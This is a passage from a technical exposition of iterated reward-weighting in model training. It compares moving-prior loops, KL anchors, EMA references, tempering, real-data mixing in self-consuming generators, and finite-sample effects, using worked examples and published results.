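Shifting and scaling the rewards affect the two kinds of weight differently. In the running example, a raw weight removes A in the first round because its reward is 0. The other three answers then share the probability in the proportions 0.30 : 0.09 : 0.01 × 2^k, and D overtakes B after log 30/log 2, or 4.9 rounds. Adding 1 to every reward delays this to 8.4 rounds and makes A lose its probability gradually, whereas doubling every reward has no effect. With exponential weights, an added constant cancels, but doubling the rewards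 has the same effect as halving β.

The formula π₀·r^k covers a single decision with a fixed reward. Štrupl and colleagues prove convergence for tasks with many decisions, where each action's weight is the total reward expected from then on under the current policy. This weight changes from round to round because an action is worth more when better actions follow it.

The proof shows that these expected totals rise in every round. Because they are also bounded, they converge. The policy then concentrates on the actions that are best under the limiting values, which the proof shows are optimal. With finitely many states and actions, the gap from the optimal values shrinks at least geometrically. The result assumes strictly positive rewards and an exact fit in each round, so it doesn't cover a neural network that only approximates the target.

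Štrupl and colleagues allow rewards to be rescaled or shifted but not exponentiated, because they found that exponentiating them can change which policy is optimal. This can happen when rewards are random. Suppose one answer receives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, while another always receives 1.2. The second has the higher average reward. At β = 1, however, the average of exp(r) is 4.2 for the first and 3.3 for the second, so repeated exponential weighting converges to the first. The problem doesn't arise with a deterministic checker, but it could with a panel of human raters who disagree.

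### When the reward changes between rounds

Trainers often retrain the reward model or repair the checker partway through a loop. If round i uses the reward r_i, the same induction gives

π_k(y) = π₀(y) exp([r₁(y) + r₂(y) + … + r_k(y)]/β) / C

with C again the normalizer. The rewards add up in the exponent, and their order makes no difference to the final policy. The result is the same as k rounds with the average of all the rewards.

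An early mistake therefore stays in the sum. Suppose that after the first round of the running example, someone discovers that D is wrong and changes its reward from 2 to 0. After a second round with the corrected checker, the exponent is 2 for B, C and D, and D has a probability of 2.1 percent. If the checker had been right from the start, D's probability would be 0.3 percent. Further correct rounds lower D's probability, but its odds against any other answer remain e², or about 7.4, times what they would have been without the mistake.

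With a fixed reference, the same correction would produce exactly the target defined by the right reward, because the old reward no longer appears in the formula. With a moving prior, the trainer has to restart from the base policy or penalize D enough to cancel the earlier gain.

### Is iteration only a smaller β?

For exact distributions, iteration reaches no policy that a single round with the appropriate β couldn't reach. The policy after k rounds at β is the fixed-reference target at β/k, so anyone who wants the policy after five rounds at β = 1 could aim at β = 0.2 from the start. Everything that holds for the fixed target also holds here with β/k in place of β.

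With a moving prior, the effective temperature depends on the number of rounds, which people tend to choose for other reasons. They may stop when the computing budget runs out or when a test score no longer improves. Doubling the number of rounds halves the effective temperature, whereas it does not change the target when the reference is fixed. Two teams that both report β = 1 may therefore have trained towards very different policies if one ran two rounds and the other ran ten. In the example, the model would usually give B after two rounds and almost always give D after ten.

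The usual measurements can miss this drift. In the running example, each of the first five policies is within 0.15 of its predecessor in KL divergence, and the five steps sum to 0.68, yet the fifth policy is 3.31 from the base policy. This is possible because the KL divergence between the first and last policies can be larger than the sum of the divergences between successive ones. A trainer who monitors only the change from the last policy would see a similarly small number each round and might conclude that the policy has stayed close to the base.

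Taking several steps still has advantages. In each of five rounds at β = 1, the largest weight is 7.4 times the smallest. A single round at β = 0.2 would need weights that differ by a factor of about 22,000, so a few samples could dominate the fit. Shu and colleagues recommend moderate steps partly for this reason, and also because each new round draws its samples from an improved policy.

One suggestion is to choose the final temperature first and then set the number of rounds to match. The match is approximate because k rounds at a constant β give an exponent of k/β, which can miss the target by up to 1/(2β). At β = 1, a trainer aiming for an effective temperature of 0.29 needs about 3.4 rounds and has to use three. Adjusting β slightly would remove the error.

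People cannot make this choice in the process that Ferbach and colleagues describe. They enlarge the pictures they like, some of these end up in training datasets, and the next generation of models learns from them. If the datasets contained only these pictures, the exponent would grow by about one with each generation. Real datasets also contain photographs and other human work, which pull each new model back towards the original distribution.

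## Penalties and data that pull back towards the base policy

An *anchor* is anything that pulls every round back towards the base policy, such as human work in the training dataset or a KL penalty to the base policy. Anchored loops lie between the fixed-reference target and moving-prior iteration. The reward exponent c is 1/β for the fixed target and k/β after k moving-prior rounds, so when the anchor is a penalty, c gives the loop's exact position between the two.

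### Penalizing the distance from two policies

Suppose each round maximizes the average reward minus two penalties:

Σ π(y) r(y) − α KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/η − α) KL(π ‖ π_k)

The coefficient α sets the pull towards the base policy. The second penalty limits the move away from the latest policy, π_k, and the two coefficients add up to 1/η. The same steps as for a single penalty give the optimum:

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(αη) · π_k(y)^(1−αη) · exp(η·r(y))

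When α = 0, this is moving-prior iteration at temperature β = 1/η. When αη = 1, the second penalty vanishes and one round reaches the fixed-reference target at temperature α.

The same update appears in research on learning from comparisons between answers. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes Nash-MD, an algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. Nash-MD first forms the normalized mixture π_k^(1−αη)·π₀^(αη), then improves on it with a KL penalty for moving away from it. If the reward is fixed, these two steps combine into the formula above. In Nash-MD, however, the "reward" is the chance that a rater prefers an answer to one drawn from the mixture. This chance changes as the policy improves, so the next formula doesn't cover Nash-MD.

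To follow c, suppose π_k is the base policy times exp(c_k·r), normalized. In the update, the powers of the base policy add up to αη + (1 − αη) = 1, so the base policy keeps its full weight. The exponent becomes

c_{k+1} = (1 − αη)·c_k + η

Each round therefore shrinks the distance between c and 1/α by a factor of 1 − αη. Starting from c₀ = 0, this gives

c_k = [1 − (1 − αη)^k] / α

At first, c grows by almost η per round, about as fast as it would without an anchor. It then levels off at 1/α, the exponent of the fixed-reference target at temperature α. The table shows c for η = 1.

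| Rounds | No anchor | α = 0.001 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 19.8 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 48.8 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 394 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit | none | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |

A short anchored run can look like moving-prior iteration. In the four-answer example, D overtakes B in the fourth round both without an anchor and with α = 0.1, although its lead is smaller with the anchor (odds of 1.04 instead of 1.8). The exponent reaches half its limit after about 0.7/(αη) rounds, which is seven rounds at α = 0.1 but almost 700 at α = 0.001, the value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. If a trainer uses such a small penalty and stops after 50 rounds, the policy is almost the same as it would be without an anchor.

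A strong enough anchor prevents D from overtaking B. D needs an exponent of 3.4 to do so, which it never reaches if α is above 0.29. The anchor also keeps the average reward below its maximum however long the loop runs, whereas Huang and colleagues' bound for the unanchored loop shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The anchor also makes the effect of old mistakes fade. If the reward changes between rounds, each later round multiplies an earlier reward's contribution to the log-odds by 1 − αη. Without an anchor, the checker's first-round mistake about D left D's odds permanently 7.4 times too high. With α = 0.1 and η = 1, they are 2 times too high after ten more rounds and 1.3 times too high after twenty.

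### A running average of past policies

Some trainers let the reference follow the policy slowly. Suppose each round reweights the reference by exp(r/β), and the next reference is an average of the old reference and the new policy. The average is over log-probabilities, with weight τ on the new policy. The policy's exponent is always 1/β above the reference's, and the averaging closes a fraction τ of that gap. The reference's exponent therefore rises by τ/β a round, and after k exact rounds the policy has

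c_k = [1 + (k − 1)τ] / β

A running average limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far. With β = 1 and τ = 0.1, the exponent c is 1.9 after ten rounds and 5.9 after fifty. It grows more slowly than in the anchored loop with α = 0.1, but in round 92 it passes 10, which the anchored loop never exceeds.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (EMA stands for exponential moving average) tests a reference of this kind in language-model training. Unlike the derivation above, its method averages the network's weights instead of its log-probabilities and takes small gradient steps instead of solving each round exactly. The paper doesn't state the τ/β rule, but its equations for the lag between the current and averaged weights can be used to check it.

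Consider one direction in the space of weights. Let g be the reward gradient, ℓ the learning rate, and f the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to a change in that direction. If g and f change very slowly, the lag settles at

ℓg / (τ + ℓβf)

The averaged weights move by τ times this lag at each step, which can be rewritten as

(τ/β) · (g/f) / [1 + τ/(ℓβf)]

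To first order, moving the weights by g/f raises c by one if the network can represent the reweighting. So c grows by τ/β per step, times a reduction factor that is close to 1 when τ is small (0.98 for τ = 0.01 and ℓβf = 0.5). With τ = 0 the reference is fixed, and the lag settles at g/(βf), which corresponds to c = 1/β, as it should. The match is only local, because the equations assume a constant gradient, but the gradient shrinks once the answers earn similar rewards. The paper also penalizes each token separately and ignores a token's effect on later divergence, so the formula for whole answers may not hold exactly in its experiments.

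The method in *EMA Policy Gradient* raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, from 50.8 percent with GRPO to 53.9 percent. For a three-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, accuracy on the HotpotQA question set rose from 29.7 to 45.8 percent, though the paper's conference abstract gives 44.1 percent. In both comparisons the method also used a new way to estimate the KL penalty, so the moving reference may account for only part of the gain. Accuracy can also rise while the policy drifts steadily away from the base policy, since a growing exponent raises the average reward.

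### Tempering the previous policy

Another way to restrain the loop is to flatten the previous policy before reweighting it. Tempering raises its probabilities to a power a below 1 and normalizes them:

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y)^a · exp(η·r(y))

After k exact rounds, the reward exponent is η(1 − a^k)/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and η = 1, it takes the same values as in the loop with α = 0.1, including the limit of 10. But here no separate factor restores the base policy, so its own power falls too:

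π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(a^k) · exp(c_k·r(y))

The exponent on the base policy is 0.35 after ten rounds, 0.12 after twenty and 0.005 after fifty. Answer B starts out 3.3 times as likely as answer C, which has the same reward. This ratio falls to 1.5 after ten rounds and 1.2 after twenty, and it approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

The two loops match in c because tempering also anchors the policy, but to the uniform distribution instead of the base policy. The tempered update maximizes the average reward plus an entropy bonus, minus a KL penalty to the previous policy. Up to a constant, the entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty to the uniform distribution. The loop with α = 0.1 ends at the base policy times exp(10r), while the tempered loop ends at the uniform distribution times exp(10r).

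This would be a poor limit for a language model. If a checker reads only the last number, every string of tokens that ends in 408 gets the same reward, and almost all such strings are gibberish. The base policy produces these gibberish strings extremely rarely, but in the tempered limit each one is as likely as a clear solution. Exact tempering leads to this distribution, though a real loop would probably stop long before reaching it, and a network may not be able to represent it.

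Control engineers have good reason to want this effect. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that has to learn how a machine responds while steering it. (LQR, the linear quadratic regulator, is a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.) The controller adds random variation to its commands because it can't identify the machine's behaviour if they follow a fixed rule. Its policy is a bell curve centred on the intended command.

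They prove that when each policy becomes the next reference unchanged, with a constant penalty weight, the variance of the commands falls roughly as 1/k, so the controller stops experimenting over time. With tempering, the variance stays above a fixed floor. In their update, each round multiplies a scaled version of the accumulated precision (the inverse of the variance) by a and adds a new term from the costs. After k rounds, the initial policy's contribution carries a factor of a^k, as the base policy's does in the derivation above. The update shows the same cap on sharpening and the same loss of the starting policy as the fixed-reward formula, although the two aren't identical because the controller's costs change as it improves. The controller loses nothing of value when its initial randomness disappears, but a language model's base policy contains its knowledge of language.

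### Mixing in data from the base policy

An anchor can also enter through the training data, with no penalty at all. In the data-mixing version of their curation model, Ferbach and colleagues train each generator on reference data and on pictures that users picked from K candidates:

p_{t+1}(y) = [1/(1+λ)]·p_ref(y) + [λ/(1+λ)]·p_t(y)·H(y)

Here p_ref is the reference distribution, either human data or the initial generator, and H(y) is the factor by which users' picks raise or lower the share of picture y. The number λ is the ratio of picked pictures to reference data, so λ = 1/4 means a fifth of the training data comes from users' picks.

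If p_t starts at p_ref and λ is below 1/(K − 1), they prove that

KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

after any number of rounds. With K = 4 and λ = 1/4, the bound is −log 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The proof uses the fact that picking one of K candidates can multiply a picture's share by at most K. Suppose no picture is more than four times as likely as under p_ref. In the next round, the reference data contribute 0.8 times its reference probability and the picks at most 0.2 × 4 × 4 = 3.2 times, which again adds up to four.

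The condition on λ requires picked answers to make up less than 1/K of the data, so with four candidates the result covers only loops with more than 75 percent reference data. The bound can also be very loose. In the four-answer example where picked answers make up a fifth of the data, the loop settles only 0.02 nats from the base policy even with unlimited candidates. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value by an amount that depends on the spread of the rewards. For the example with K = 4 and λ = 1/4, their formula guarantees only a small rise, from 1.734 to at least 1.747.

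Reference data make up a fraction 1/(1+λ) of each round's training data, so for every λ and K, no answer's probability can fall below that fraction of its reference value, however low its reward. Exponential reweighting has no such fixed lower bound.

The resulting distribution is therefore a different kind of reweighting. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derive the equilibrium for many candidates and a fixed reward. If s is the share of picked data, it is

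p(y) = (1 − s)·p_ref(y) / [1 − s·exp(r(y))/Z]

where Z is the average of exp(r) under p itself. Expanding the fraction as a geometric series turns it into

p(y) = (1 − s)·p_ref(y)·[1 + s·exp(r)/Z + s²·exp(2r)/Z² + …]

The resulting distribution is a blend of the reference distribution and its reweightings at exponents 1, 2, 3 and so on. A blend of exponentials is generally not an exponential, so no single value of c describes it. The exception is pass/fail rewards, where there are only two reward levels and some c always reproduces the ratio between their weights.

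The next table compares the equilibrium for s = 0.5 in the four-answer example with an exponential reweighting that has the same average reward.

| Policy | A (r = 0) | B (r = 1) | C (r = 1) | D (r = 2) | Average reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Half base data, half picks | 0.346 | 0.235 | 0.071 | 0.348 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
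| Exponential, c = 2.05 | 0.142 | 0.551 | 0.165 | 0.143 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Data mixing leaves much more probability on both the worst answer and the best than the exponential policy does. A keeps appearing in the base data, while the picks concentrate on D. D becomes 35 times as likely as in the base policy, even though half of every training set comes from that policy. The exponential policy reaches the same average reward at a smaller KL divergence because it is the optimum for that trade-off. B and C keep their base odds in both cases.

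### Image experiments with and without real data

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. They first trained an image generator on the 50,000 training photographs. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, a simulated user chose 2,500 of them, and the generator trained on those. A separate image classifier supplied the rewards.

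In the first experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds without real photographs, the generator collapsed to airplanes and the average reward rose steadily. In the second, the reward depended on the classifier's confidence in its top choice, whatever the class, yet the class proportions became more and more uneven. The researchers attribute this to the classifier, which is more confident about some classes than others, so repeated selection turns small differences in confidence into large differences in frequency.

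They then repeated the confidence experiment with real photographs at λ = 1/2, so that two-thirds of the training data were real. The classes stayed roughly equal in size. The average reward rose for a time and then levelled off, which agrees with the theory's prediction of a limited gain. But at λ = 1/2 the KL bound applies only if users choose between two candidates, so it does little to explain why a loop with more candidates stays stable. The main plots show single runs, although three repeats gave similar results.

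### Hostile choices and changing tastes

Real data limit how far users' choices, good or bad, can move the generator. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a company that pays people to pick bad images on a rival's platform. It splits the effect of a round into two parts. Genuine users raise the average of the exponentiated reward, exp(r), in proportion to its variance. Hostile users raise or lower that average depending on the covariance between their exponentiated rewards and the genuine ones.

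A negative covariance removes the guarantee of improvement but does not necessarily cause a decline. In the four-answer example, suppose the hostile users exactly reverse the rewards, giving 2 to A and 0 to D. In the limit of many candidates, these users would have to make about 60 percent of the first round's choices before the average fell. A is already the most common answer, so hostile choices can change the distribution less than genuine ones can.

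To test an attack on CIFAR-10, Wei and Zhang gave the ten classes a fixed order of preference, with airplanes first, and flipped 20 percent of the preference labels. With no labels flipped, the generator moved towards airplanes. When an algorithm chose the flips to do the most damage, the generator moved towards the least preferred classes and the average reward kept falling. Random flips had a weaker and less consistent effect.

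Adding real photographs to the attacked loop brought the generator's output closer to the photographs, but it didn't restore the users' preferences. An anchor can weaken the influence of dishonest choices, but it also weakens the influence of honest ones because it has no information about which are which.

Wei, Xie and colleagues simulate users whose preferences move slightly each round towards whatever the generator now produces. Without real data, the early preference decides the outcome. On CIFAR-10, users who initially preferred airplanes drove the share of airplanes from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in twenty rounds, and users who initially preferred cats drove the generator towards cats. When 90 percent of each training set was real, both runs stayed close to equal class proportions.

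They describe the second result as consistent with their theorem, which guarantees a single equilibrium if the share of picked data is small enough. But at the sharpness of choice used in this experiment, the guarantee applies only to shares below about one in ten billion, and the experiment used one in ten. They acknowledge that their constants are worst-case. The experiment suggests that the stability extends far beyond the conditions the theorem covers, though slow movement could still appear after the twenty rounds tested.

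The floor from the mixing formula fits their measurements better. In another test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8 percent of the output while users favoured airplanes. When half the training data are real and split evenly among the classes, the floor for each class is 5 percent, and the four classes ended between 5.9 and 7.7 percent. With 80 percent real data, the floor is 8 percent, and the four classes ended between 9.7 and 11.3 percent.

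The researchers then included more of the classes at risk in the real data, and all four stayed above 8 percent with only a third of the data real. At the prices they assumed for collecting each kind of image, this cost about a third less than using 80 percent real data, divided evenly among the classes. It also moved the anchor, because the reference data no longer had the original proportions of the ten classes.

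## What finite samples and imperfect fitting change

One sharp round at β = 0.2 and five mild rounds at β = 1 reach the same policy only if every round is exact. In practice, training uses a limited number of sampled answers and a network that fits them imperfectly. The later mild rounds sample from improved policies, but how much this helps depends largely on whether the network generalizes beyond the answers it has seen.

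### Answers missing from the sample

In one-shot training, the trainer samples the base policy once, weights the answers and fits the network to them. Shu and colleagues work out exactly what the answers missing from that sample cost. Let S be the set of stored answers and π\*(S) the total probability that the fixed-reference target gives them. A policy Q falls short of the maximum of J by β KL(Q ‖ π\*). If Q gives only answers in S, the divergence splits into two parts:

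KL(Q ‖ π\*) = KL(Q ‖ π\*_S) + log[1/π\*(S)]

Here π\*_S is the target restricted to S and renormalized. A perfect fit removes the first part of the loss but not the second, so the loss is at least β log[1/π\*(S)].

If the sample in the four-answer example contains A, B and C but not D, the loss depends on β. At β = 1, the target gives D only 4 percent, and missing it lowers reward by 0.04 units. At β = 0.2, the target gives D 79 percent, and missing it lowers reward by 0.31. Sharper targets put more weight on rare answers like D, so more reward is lost when the sample lacks them. Forty base samples have about a two-in-three chance of missing D, and it takes about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. More passes over the stored data can't add D if the sample missed it.

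For long answers, the formula makes more sense when applied to kinds of answer than to exact strings. Eight stored solutions to a mathematics problem account for almost none of the target's probability, so applying the formula to exact strings would give an enormous loss. But a network fitted to those eight solutions also produces many similar ones.

If every stored answer to a prompt is wrong, all the exponential weights are equal, and the fit imitates the base policy's wrong answers. If the weights are the raw pass/fail rewards instead, they are all zero, and the prompt drops out of training. The prompt also drops out under common reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, because they compare each answer's reward with the prompt's average, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. According to *Reasoning Arena* (2026), all-wrong groups are very common early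 in training, while the policy is still weak.

### The variance cost of a sharp step

Even a sample that contains right answers may have too few of them to support a sharp target. Suppose right answers to a prompt have a probability of 0.01 under the base policy and 0.9 under the target. With pass/fail rewards, this requires a temperature of about 0.147, which gives a right answer 891 times the weight of a wrong one. Among 1,000 samples, about ten are right, and those ten carry 90 percent of the total weight.

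The *effective sample size* puts a number on this. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would give estimates of about the same precision. With weights scaled to average 1, it equals the actual sample size divided by the average squared weight. For a pass/fail reward, that average is

q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a right answer under the base policy and q its probability under the target. In the example this is 0.81/0.01 + 0.01/0.99, or about 81, so the 1,000 samples are worth about 12. No choice of reward scale avoids the cost, because the formula contains only the two probabilities.

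Five rounds at β = 0.74 reach the same final policy. The probability of a correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.04, 0.13, 0.37, 0.70 and 0.90, and the effective sample size falls by at most a factor of 1.5 in any round.

This comparison makes the mild rounds seem to need fewer samples than they do. In the first round, the same ten or so right answers determine how common right answers will be in the next policy. If the sample happens to contain 13 instead of ten, the odds of a right answer come out about 30 percent too high, and the later rounds multiply those odds without correcting the error. If each new policy depended only on the weighted samples, five mild rounds of 1,000 samples each would estimate the final odds no better than one sharp step with 1,000.

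The mild rounds have an advantage if the network can learn to write new right answers from the first ten. The expected number of right answers then grows from ten in the first round to 38, 133, 373 and 698 in the next four, so the final policy is trained on a much broader sample.

Trainers sometimes cap the largest weights to keep training stable when β is small, but a cap changes the target distribution. If the weights average 1 and none can exceed 10, correct answers with a total base probability of 0.01 can't rise above 0.10, however small β is.

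### Resampling between rounds

Shu and colleagues also prove that exact rounds find rare answers more often than the same number of base samples would. Suppose a rare answer has a base probability of 0.01 and its reward exceeds every other answer's by exactly β. Each exact round then multiplies the rare answer's odds by e. The table gives the chances of sampling this answer, called a hit, with eight samples per round.

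| Round | Probability of the rare answer | Chance of a hit this round | Chance of a hit so far | Same number of base samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.169 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.355 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.33 |

After forty samples, the chance of at least one hit is 0.997 with resampling and 0.33 without it.

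The calculation assumes that every round is exact, even before the rare answer has been sampled. In the calculation, the answer's probability rises from 0.010 to 0.027 after the first round even if all eight samples miss it, which happens 92 percent of the time. In those cases, the training data contain neither the answer nor its reward, so the network can raise the answer's probability only by generalizing from other answers or other prompts.

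Suppose instead that the probability stays at 0.01 until the first hit. Then every sample before that hit is in effect a base sample, and the chance of at least one hit in forty is 0.33, the same as without resampling. The whole gain in the table therefore comes from assumed generalization. Shu and colleagues' bound for approximate rounds, which subtracts each round's deviation from the exact policy, also gives 0.33 for a sampler stuck at the base probability.

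In a third, worse case, the eight samples completely define the next policy. If they miss the answer, it is lost permanently, so the chance of ever sampling it is only 0.08.

### Whether models improve before the first hit

The evidence on this kind of generalization is mixed. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on a fixed set of 1,024 prompts. They then continued training from one checkpoint twice, varying only the randomness of the sampling. They counted a prompt as solved if at least one of 64 answers was right. In one continuation, an average of 120 prompts became solved and 116 became unsolved. In the other, the averages were 118 and 103.

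A prompt with a constant pass rate of 1 percent would count as solved in 47 percent of such tests, so chance could explain much of this movement. But wrong answers to the prompts that became solved had shown more uncertainty in their opening tokens than wrong answers to prompts that stayed unsolved, so the newly solved prompts were not a random selection. The model may have been closer to solving them than its rewards showed.

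Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physics problems, including some that it almost never solved. Reward raised a problem's solve rate only after the model had sampled a success on that same problem. Yang also compared 20 released models with the models they started from, mostly on problems outside their training data. He took each trained model's score on problems its predecessor got wrong in all eight tries, and subtracted the predecessor's score on problems the trained model got wrong in all eight. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. The controlled physics run was small, but both results suggest that training on successes from other problems is rarely enough to make a hard problem solvable.

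A model that never samples a right answer to a task can still learn it if training includes related easier problems. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), several methods made no progress on such a task. Training succeeded once the data included easier versions that the model could sometimes solve, and what it learned from them carried over to the hard ones.

Partial credit can also start learning when no sample earns the full reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks on which no sampled program passed every test, so the model learned nothing when only complete passes were rewarded. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed changed the model enough that a few programs passed completely, and the researchers then switched to the stricter reward. When they used only the partial reward, it stopped helping after about 100 steps, with complete passes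 still below 0.01 percent.

In both cases, the model first earned rewards on answers it could already sample, and these required some of the same skills as the answers it could not sample. A loop whose prompts are related in this way might come close to the exact calculation. For an isolated hard prompt, the figure of 0.33 from plain repeated sampling is a better guide than 0.997.

### Rounds that stop early

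Trainers usually stop a round after a set number of steps, whether or not the network has reached that round's target. Huang and colleagues, for example, take 100 gradient steps before changing the reference in one of their experiments. Suppose that a round covers only a fraction φ of the distance to its target, measured in log-probabilities. The new policy is then

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y)^(1−φ) · [π_k(y) exp(r(y)/β)]^φ = π_k(y) exp(φ·r(y)/β)

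A round that completes only a fraction φ of its update adds φ/β to the reward exponent c instead of 1/β. Ten rounds that each stop halfway produce the same policy as five complete ones, so the number of rounds alone doesn't determine c.

Real optimizers don't usually follow this path. A simple model might store one adjustable score for each answer and make the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The first gradient steps change each score in proportion to the gap between the answer's target and current probabilities. The table compares these steps with the complete update for the four-answer example at β = 1.

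| Answer | Current probability | Target probability | Initial change in score (relative rate) | Change in score for the exact update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.346 | −0.254 | 0 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.470 | +0.170 | +1 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.141 | +0.051 | +1 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.043 | +0.033 | +2 |

Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exact update raises D's score by one more than B's and leaves the difference between B's and C's scores unchanged. But at the start of training, B's score rises relative to both C's and D's because B is more common. Completing the fit would correct this, but if every round stops early, the error can accumulate.

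*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the same effect in a toy GRPO experiment with three equally correct outputs. The output sampled most often received the largest updates, and its lead over the other two grew until it had nearly all the probability. The exact formula would have preserved the starting odds. A language model shares its parameters among answers, so it won't follow the table closely, but ordinary gradient training doesn't guarantee that equally rewarded answers keep their odds partway through a round.

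Shu and colleagues give a bound that allows for imperfect fits. Choose any comparison policy π†, and let ε be the amount by which an imperfect fit increases the KL divergence from π† to the new policy. Averaged over K rounds, the loop's reward falls short of π†'s by at most

β KL(π† ‖ π₀)/K + (r_max − r_min)²/(8β) + β × (average ε)

If the comparison policy always gives D, the first two terms of the bound come to 1.42 for five rounds at β = 1, while the actual average shortfall with exact rounds is 1.01. The errors add rather than multiply, so the bound remains useful if they are small. But a first round that leaves D at 0.010 instead of raising it to 0.043 has an error of log 4.26, or 1.45. Errors of that size in every round would raise the bound above 2, the largest possible shortfall, so the bound guarantees nothing when samples keep missing the best answer.

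### Changes on prompts without a reward

The exact formula treats each prompt separately, so if a prompt isn't in the training set, no reward applies to it and its distribution should stay the same. But a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one set of problems changes its answers to others.

Shu and colleagues measured some of these changes after training Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. They used four tests of common sense and reading to compare their one-shot method with ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions.

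| Test | Base model | One-shot exponential weights | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 71.22 | 71.01 | 70.35 |
| HellaSwag | 81.80 | 81.13 | 80.56 |
| Winogrande | 65.19 | 64.94 | 63.14 |
| RACE-high | 79.25 | 79.93 | 84.33 |

Training on the model's own reweighted answers changed its scores less than training on the worked solutions did on all four tests. This fits the idea that training on samples from the base policy keeps a model closer to that policy, although these are single runs and some of the differences are tiny. The changes can also be improvements. RACE-high scores, for example, rose five points after training on arithmetic solutions.

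### Random loss among equally rewarded answers

Finite samples also reduce diversity among answers with the same reward. In the extreme case, each prompt keeps n samples and the next policy reproduces their frequencies exactly. Diversity can be measured by H, the probability that two independent draws from the old policy differ. Two draws from the new policy pick the same stored sample with probability 1/n, and so match. Otherwise they pick two separate samples, which were drawn independently from the old policy and so differ with probability H. The expected diversity after one round is therefore (1 − 1/n)H.

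With eight kept samples, each round multiplies diversity by 7/8 on average, leaving 0.51 of its starting value after five rounds and 0.26 after ten. With 1,000 kept samples, five rounds reduce diversity by only half a percent.

Suppose B and C tie for the highest reward and start with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. With eight kept samples, C has a 12 percent chance of disappearing in the first round. If the loop runs long enough, every run loses one of the answers, leaving B alone in 77 percent of runs and C alone in the other 23 percent. The average over many runs still keeps the base odds, as the exact formula predicts. This randomness could also explain why a few runs in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 settled on the number that the base policy gave less often.

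Population geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift. In their model, each generation is a random sample of the last, and one variant eventually replaces all the others even if it has no advantage. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the comparison to models trained on their own output. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that the match is exact for a model that only counts single words, if each generation replaces all the previous text. Under those conditions, a word missing from one generation's sample never returns.

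Unlike these counting models, neural networks begin with a great deal of knowledge and share it across prompts. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares real learners with the genetic model and describes their behaviour as drift plus a measurable bias. Incomplete gradient training adds one such bias, seen in the table of scores above, by favouring the common answer when drift alone would favour none. In the same framework, adding verified real data to each generation can restore lost answers.

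The speed of the loss of variety also depends on the model. *Break Step* (2026) reports self-training loops in which eight small language models each wrote 4,200 continuations per generation and trained on 2,100 that passed a quality filter. StableLM and Granite models were among the fastest to lose variety in their vocabulary, and SmolLM2-1.7B was the slowest. All eight had the same sample size, so the factor of 1 − 1/n can't explain the differences.

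### One-shot and refreshed runs compared

Shu and colleagues compared one-shot training with a refreshed version, which is moving-prior iteration with new samples in each round. They used eight samples per prompt on GSM8K. For programming, they trained on the AceCode-87K set with sixteen samples per prompt and tested on HumanEval. The table shows each method's best accuracy during training, in percent.

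| Test and model | Base | GRPO | One-shot | Refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 48.29 | 53.17 | 54.44 | 55.46 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 87.72 | 90.01 | 90.67 | 91.69 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 92.03 | 93.81 | 95.12 | 96.39 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.39 | 90.75 | 92.39 | 94.13 |

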